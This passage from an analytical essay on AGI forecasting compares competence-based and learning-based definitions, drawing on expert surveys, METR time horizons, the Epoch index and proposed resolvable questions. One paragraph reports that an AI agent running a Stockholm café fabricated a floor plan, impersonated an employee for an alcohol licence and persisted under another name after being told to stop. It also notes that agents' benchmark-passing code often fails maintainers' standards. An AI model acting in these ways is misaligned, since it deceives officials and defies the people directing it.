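The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then asked when this would happen if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80%, so 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not.

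| Year | Experts' probability, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability (multiplied by 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Someone who held all of these median views would reach even odds around 2057, though this date is approximate because the medians for different questions may come from different people. A footnote in the institute's report also describes the milestone as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

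The panel may have been too cautious, at least about software. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on the longest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The panel's median forecasts for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert still expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. But software is among the things AI does best, and the institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so even a large error about programming would not necessarily make a forecaster's 2050 date wrong.

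An older survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts, even when the milestones are almost the same. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Logically, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that does every task better than people can also do every job. Yet the change of wording added 69 years. In a reply about *The case for AGI by 2030*, a writer who discusses the survey suspects that the researchers didn't think about the question very carefully. Another possibility is that "task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation" brings to mind jobs such as surgeon or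 head teacher, which require judgement and responsibility. If so, some respondents may have dated competence at isolated tasks in one question and something closer to learning a whole job in the other.

The 69-year difference is many times larger than the four years between Patel's two bets. Comparing a competence date from one survey with a learning date from another therefore gives almost no evidence about which ability will come first. The two surveys' competence dates are also hard to compare. The 2026 panel ignored physical work and let the machine cost five times as much as a person, which should have made its milestone easier to reach in those respects. Its experts also answered after more than two years of further progress, but their date was three years later than the other survey's.

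### The 2025 bets in December 2026

Patel made his tax bet partly against Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had told him that by the end of 2026 an AI should be able to do a user's taxes on request, except for deciding the borderline cases. That deadline is this month.

AI has become very good at the well-defined parts of such work. Wiblin reports that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI does much worse on longer, messier work. On AA-Briefcase, where a model must complete a month's work using thousands of disorganised files, Fable 5 met every requirement only about 3% of the time. Patel's tax job would take a manager a week, so it probably falls between these two tests.

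A café in Stockholm is a closer comparison. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent in charge of the café's hiring, supplies and official paperwork. The agent arranged electricity and broadband and applied for permission to put seats outside, but it made up the floor plan for the application. It also impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. A tax agent that invented a missing receipt would also be fabricating a document, with worse consequences.

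These results date from July 2026 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra has since improved on the computer-use scores of OpenAI's previous model. Patel's bet also requires only the standard of a competent manager, which may be lower than it sounds. Zvi recalls that accountants at a prestigious firm once left his city tax off his return. He also argues that an AI could split the job into small steps and check each one. On this evidence, Patel's 2028 looks reasonable and perhaps a little late, while the Anthropic researchers' date looks too early for an agent that could do people's taxes unsupervised.

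The learning bet has six years left, and there is less evidence on it. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, and nobody has published a test of whether a model understands an employer after six months as well as a person would. In December 2025, Patel predicted that laboratories would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He was nearly right, judging by how Anthropic and its customers described agents with memory.

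He was further off about money. He expected the models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. In July 2026 Wiblin wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Much of the revenue that Patel associated with better learning has come without it. Forecasters therefore have reason to bring forward their dates for commercially useful competence, but only a weak reason to bring forward the date for learning.

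### Which date comes later

A system can become competent at a list of jobs in two ways. Its developers can train the skills in, or it can learn the jobs itself. Let T be the year when developers could meet the competence definition by training alone, L the year when a system first learns as people do, and d the number of years that system then needs to master the jobs on the list. The competence definition gives the earlier of two dates:

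competence date = min(T, L + d)

The learning definition gives the date L, which is the later of the two dates if T comes before L. If T comes after L, the competence definition gives a later date, at most d years after L.

Suppose that L is 2032, as in Patel's bet, and d is two years. Only the 2028 below is a real forecast.

| What counts as competence | T | Competence date | Which date is later? |
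|---|---|---|---|
| A week's work on a computer, such as the tax job | 2028 | 2028 | Learning, by four years |
| Most tasks in most office jobs | 2031 | 2031 | Learning, by one year |
| Top professional standard in every office job | 2045 | 2034 | Competence, by two years |

The same forecaster can thus get an earlier date from either definition, depending on how much competence they require. In the third row, training alone would reach the required competence in 2045, but the learner reaches it in 2034. If someone accepted both 2032 for learning and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 for competence, d would have to be about 18 years. That seems long for software that can run in many copies, although the panel's date also includes the time a majority would need to agree that AGI exists. More likely, many panel members expect human-like learning well after 2032.

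Kokotajlo puts L within a year of AI that can do programming and research, so the order hardly matters. For Sutskever, d is important because his learner starts out knowing very little. If it arrived in 2035 and needed three years to become a competent doctor, lawyer and engineer, it would meet the learning definition in 2035 and a demanding competence definition in 2038. Sutskever does not say how long the learning would take.

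The wording of the learning definition can also change the order of the dates. Patel's bet covers only white-collar work, but people can also learn plumbing and nursing, so a definition that includes every job a human can learn requires a capable robot as well as a good learner. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, yet his median estimate for full automation is 2040. A looser definition gives an earlier date. Patel is still waiting for an AI to do his taxes, but someone who accepts notes as memory, as Brockman does, and counts only short tasks, such as the games Astra learned, could say that AI already meets the learning definition.

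## Which definition is easier to forecast

A milestone is easier to forecast when it has a measured trend to extend, a clear test for its arrival, and a known route to it. A growing city reaching one million people meets all three conditions. A cure for dementia may have a clear test, but it has no trend to extend and no known route. The competence definition of AGI has better trends and a better-known route than the learning definition. However, several of those trends changed speed in the past two years, and none has a point that everyone agrees is AGI.

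### Extending METR's time horizons

Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has the form

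P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance at a four-hour task and an 80% chance at a one-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

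If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from h to a target H is

months = D · log₂(H / h)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's original estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models. Starting from Opus 4.6, the two rates give these dates:

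| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (170 hours) | 3.8 | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | March 2029 | Spring 2032 |

Each extra month in the doubling time delays the working-year date by 7.4 months. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 6 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time later. The choice of target matters about as much as the doubling time, and nobody has shown which task length corresponds to AGI.

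Even short-term extrapolations can miss. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her figure in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March her forecast seemed to her much too conservative.

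She didn't treat the 12-hour figure as exact, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed real people on only five of those. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry notes that none of the tasks took more than 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecast that relies on a 2,000-hour horizon therefore extrapolates far beyond anything METR has tested.

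The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the working-year date by less than three months, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves it by about four months. Both shifts are small compared with the two-year difference between the columns of the table, so the main risk to the forecast is that the trend itself will change.

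Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that crosses the 2-to-30-minute range will seem to be speeding up even if its underlying progress is steady.

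### What the horizon leaves out

METR gives its human testers, who have never seen the project before, the same instructions as the AI agents. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

METR compares a machine's p(0), the start of its learning curve, with a person's. It runs each attempt independently, so the machine keeps nothing from one task to the next. A model that never learned from its work could double its horizon repeatedly, so the horizon measures competence almost by construction.

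If a programmer who knows a codebase does in one hour what takes a newcomer four, a model with a four-hour horizon matches one hour of that programmer's work. If that ratio were the same for all tasks, forecasters could correct for it by adding two doublings, or seven months at the faster rate. But newcomers can't do some tasks in any amount of time. For example, a new editor can't edit a video to Patel's taste because they haven't yet seen his reactions.

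The horizon does reflect some learning as tasks get longer. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A task that took a newcomer 200 hours would include weeks of getting to know the project. A model that could do many such tasks would show some ability to learn on the job, at least within one assignment.

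METR also warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that horizons in different fields probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

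A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, time horizons on real work would trail those on the benchmark by about a year and a half at the faster rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The benchmark estimates are also uncertain, because they come from converting scores on another index into time horizons well above the lengths METR could reliably measure in May.

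### An index whose slope keeps changing

That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, so it covers more than software. As with IQ, a statistical model determines the units. A ten-point rise need not be the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and no score corresponds to AGI. Epoch also gave six models some of its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

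The index's slope also changed, roughly doubling in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. These models are trained with heavy use of reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI checked four measures of progress for such a change and found no acceleration in one of them, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not been training models for those conditions.

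Another change came at Anthropic in late 2025. METR sent staff to the company for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

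How to extrapolate the steeper trend depends on what caused it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the acceleration could compound if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the boost from reasoning models a year or so after OpenAI. In that case, each company would have sped up once, by about the same factor, and progress would continue along a steeper but straight line.

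Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be. If it stays at that speed, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the speed doubles again after the first year, they will bring six. The data so far fit both scenarios. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes a position between them. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, so extra research labour evidently helps. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

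The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss changed even more sharply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

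In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep section is a one-time catch-up, and extending it through 2028 will overestimate progress. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting change, and a few more models would be enough to tell which explanation is right.

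A low loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

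### Reaching the number without the effects

A forecaster can correctly predict a model's abilities and still be wrong about its effects. Patel would once have been certain that a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Someone who shared that view in 2020 and correctly predicted that Gemini 3 would arrive in late 2025 would still have been badly wrong about the economy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he writes that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

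Revenue has since grown faster than he expected, so the second half of that remark was too pessimistic. But forecasting a competence date still usually requires predicting both when a score will reach some level and what a system with that score will be able to do at work. Trends help only with the first prediction. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* reports that when recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests, about half of those changes would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software.

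METR has begun to measure work that a computer cannot score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful, so forecasters have no trend to extend for that task.

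### Learning has almost no trend

Nobody can yet draw a trend line like METR's for learning ability. Continual Learning Bench appeared only in June 2026, and the Continual Learning Exam in October. The newest model Asawa and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7, gained less from experience than the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. A line through those two models would slope downwards, but it would not be a credible forecast.

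Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen, but in one jump within months. Nothing in the early results suggested this jump, and with some versions of the test software, scores are now close to the maximum.

The way to reach human-paced learning is also less certain. Developers can raise competence by buying more computing power, building more practice environments and paying more experts for examples, all of which have worked before. For learning at a human pace, they have several candidate methods, including notes, frequent retraining and weights that change while the model runs, but no evidence about which will be enough.

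Readers at Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 over whether AGI needs a new paradigm. One suspected that economics was delaying continual learning more than technical difficulty was, since a company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to let the old one learn. Another replied, citing Steven Byrnes, that no amount of reinforcement learning can turn a system that learned by imitation into one that learns continually. If economics is the obstacle, a slowdown in other kinds of progress would lead companies to work harder on continual learning and perhaps achieve it sooner. But if it requires a different kind of model, current trends are very weak evidence of when that model will appear.

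### Turning a guess into a yearly chance

Without a trend, forecasters rely on how often breakthroughs come. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by 2032. His reason was that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and much can change in that time.

Suppose those seven years contained two advances of the necessary size, the ability to learn from a few examples and the ability to reason. If such advances keep arriving at random at that rate, and one in three of them would solve on-the-job learning, the chance of a solution within seven years is about 49%. If only one in ten would, the chance is about 18%. The past rate comes from a rough count, and the share of advances that would solve the problem is a guess.

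Even odds over seven years are equivalent to a constant yearly chance p, where

(1 − p)⁷ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/7) ≈ 9.4%

If the yearly chance of AGI stays constant, the total probability reaches 10% about one year after June 2025 and 90% after about 23 years. Patel, however, expected the yearly chance to fall steeply after 2030, because he did not think the computing power used to train the best models could keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond then. Someone who expects automated researchers to find a better learning method would raise the yearly chance instead.

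| Yearly chance of human-like learning | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% throughout | Mid-2026 | Mid-2032 | 2048 |
| 9.4%, halving in mid-2030 | Mid-2026 | 2034 | About 2068 |
| 9.4%, rising to 30% in mid-2028 | Mid-2026 | 2029 | 2034 |

The 50% dates differ by five years, and the 90% dates by more than thirty. All three forecasts agree until mid-2028, so events before then can't show which is right.

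If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is constant, the date for even odds also moves back by a year for every year without one. If nothing has happened by December 2026, that date is again seven years away, at the end of 2033. No single year of failure is strong evidence against the forecast. Patel's estimates look a little like this. In June 2025 he gave even odds within seven years, and six months later he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten.

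### Why learning could become easier to forecast

Patel expects companies to release imperfect versions well before anyone solves the problem completely. If he is right, a yearly lottery is the wrong model, because forecasters will be able to watch the remaining gap shrink.

In another exchange at Astral Codex Ten, one reader imagined an AI that learns on the fly but needs 100 times as much repetition as the fastest human learners, and predicted a crisis well before it caught up with people. Another answered that such an agent would be useless at work, because someone would have to demonstrate a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten. Even so, forecasters could still measure its learning ability.

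Suppose testers found that the best system needed 100 times as much experience as a person, and that this ratio halved every year. Going from 100 to 1 takes 6.6 halvings, so the system would match people in under seven years. If the ratio halved every 18 months, it would take ten. The calculation is as sensitive to the rate as METR's, but the learning definition sets a target ratio of roughly one, while time horizons and the Epoch index have no such target.

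Researchers could build such a trend without waiting a decade. METR introduced time horizons in 2025 and calculated them for models going back to 2019. Asawa and colleagues could run older models through their sequences in the same way, though many would probably score close to zero. They would also need human results and a test long enough that the best systems don't reach its limit in one jump, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

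The learning definition has another advantage for long forecasts, because a forecaster doesn't have to guess what people will be paid for in 2045. Over the next two or three years, though, competence is easier to forecast, because there are already trends for competence but not for learning ability.

### Two questions that someone could settle

A forecast also needs a question whose answer people will agree on. Here is one possible wording for each definition:

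- Competence: Will a single AI system, on public sale before 2030, do at least 90% of 1,000 remote-work tasks as well as the median experienced worker, at no greater cost? A panel chooses the tasks in proportion to wages at the start of 2027 and keeps them secret. Judges compare the results without knowing who did the work.
- Learning: Will a single AI system, on public sale before 2030, reach the standard that newcomers reach after six months in at least 18 of 20 remote jobs, and still meet it three months later? It may use no more work, instruction and feedback than the median newcomer. A panel draws the jobs by lot after the system goes on sale.

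The competence question removes the ambiguity in "most tasks" by fixing the list of tasks, their weights and the threshold. The remaining problems are mostly practical. For example, the panel must send the tasks to the company's servers to test its system, so the tasks may not stay secret after the first attempt.

The learning question is harder to define precisely. If a system invents practice problems and works on them all night, someone must decide whether that practice counts towards its allowance of work. Newcomers also think about their jobs at home, and nobody counts those hours. The panel must also choose which newcomers to compare the system with.

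Here is how the two wordings handle some awkward cases:

| Case | Competence question | Learning question |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the system on the exact tasks | Yes, if nobody finds out | Unlikely to arise, because the panel draws the jobs later |
| The system keeps what it learns in notes | Makes no difference | Counts as learning |
| A thousand copies share the practice | Makes no difference | Counts only if their combined experience stays within the limit |
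| One product passes each job to a different specialist model | Unclear | Unclear |

Chance would also affect the learning question more. A system that could learn 90% of such jobs would pass 18 or more out of 20 only about 68% of the time, while one that could learn 80% would do so about 21% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 87% would almost never reach 90% by luck.

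Using more jobs would help, but the human comparison would take 50 person-years of work with five newcomers in each of 20 jobs for six months. The result would also arrive at least nine months after the system went on sale, and its developer would probably have replaced it by then. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids much of this trouble by using narrower tests. One of its long-running questions is when a system will hold a two-hour conversation that judges can't tell from a person's, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on tests of general knowledge and programming. Each part is easier to judge than a whole job, but a system could pass them all and still do a job such as bookkeeping badly. The abilities must also belong to one unified system, which raises the same doubt about specialist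 models as the last row of the table.

Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI includes a condition on learning. The system must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. This condition sets a performance standard and a limit on experience, which most definitions of AGI do not. A question about learning jobs would need a standard and a limit for every job it covered, and people would have to do those jobs first to supply the figures.
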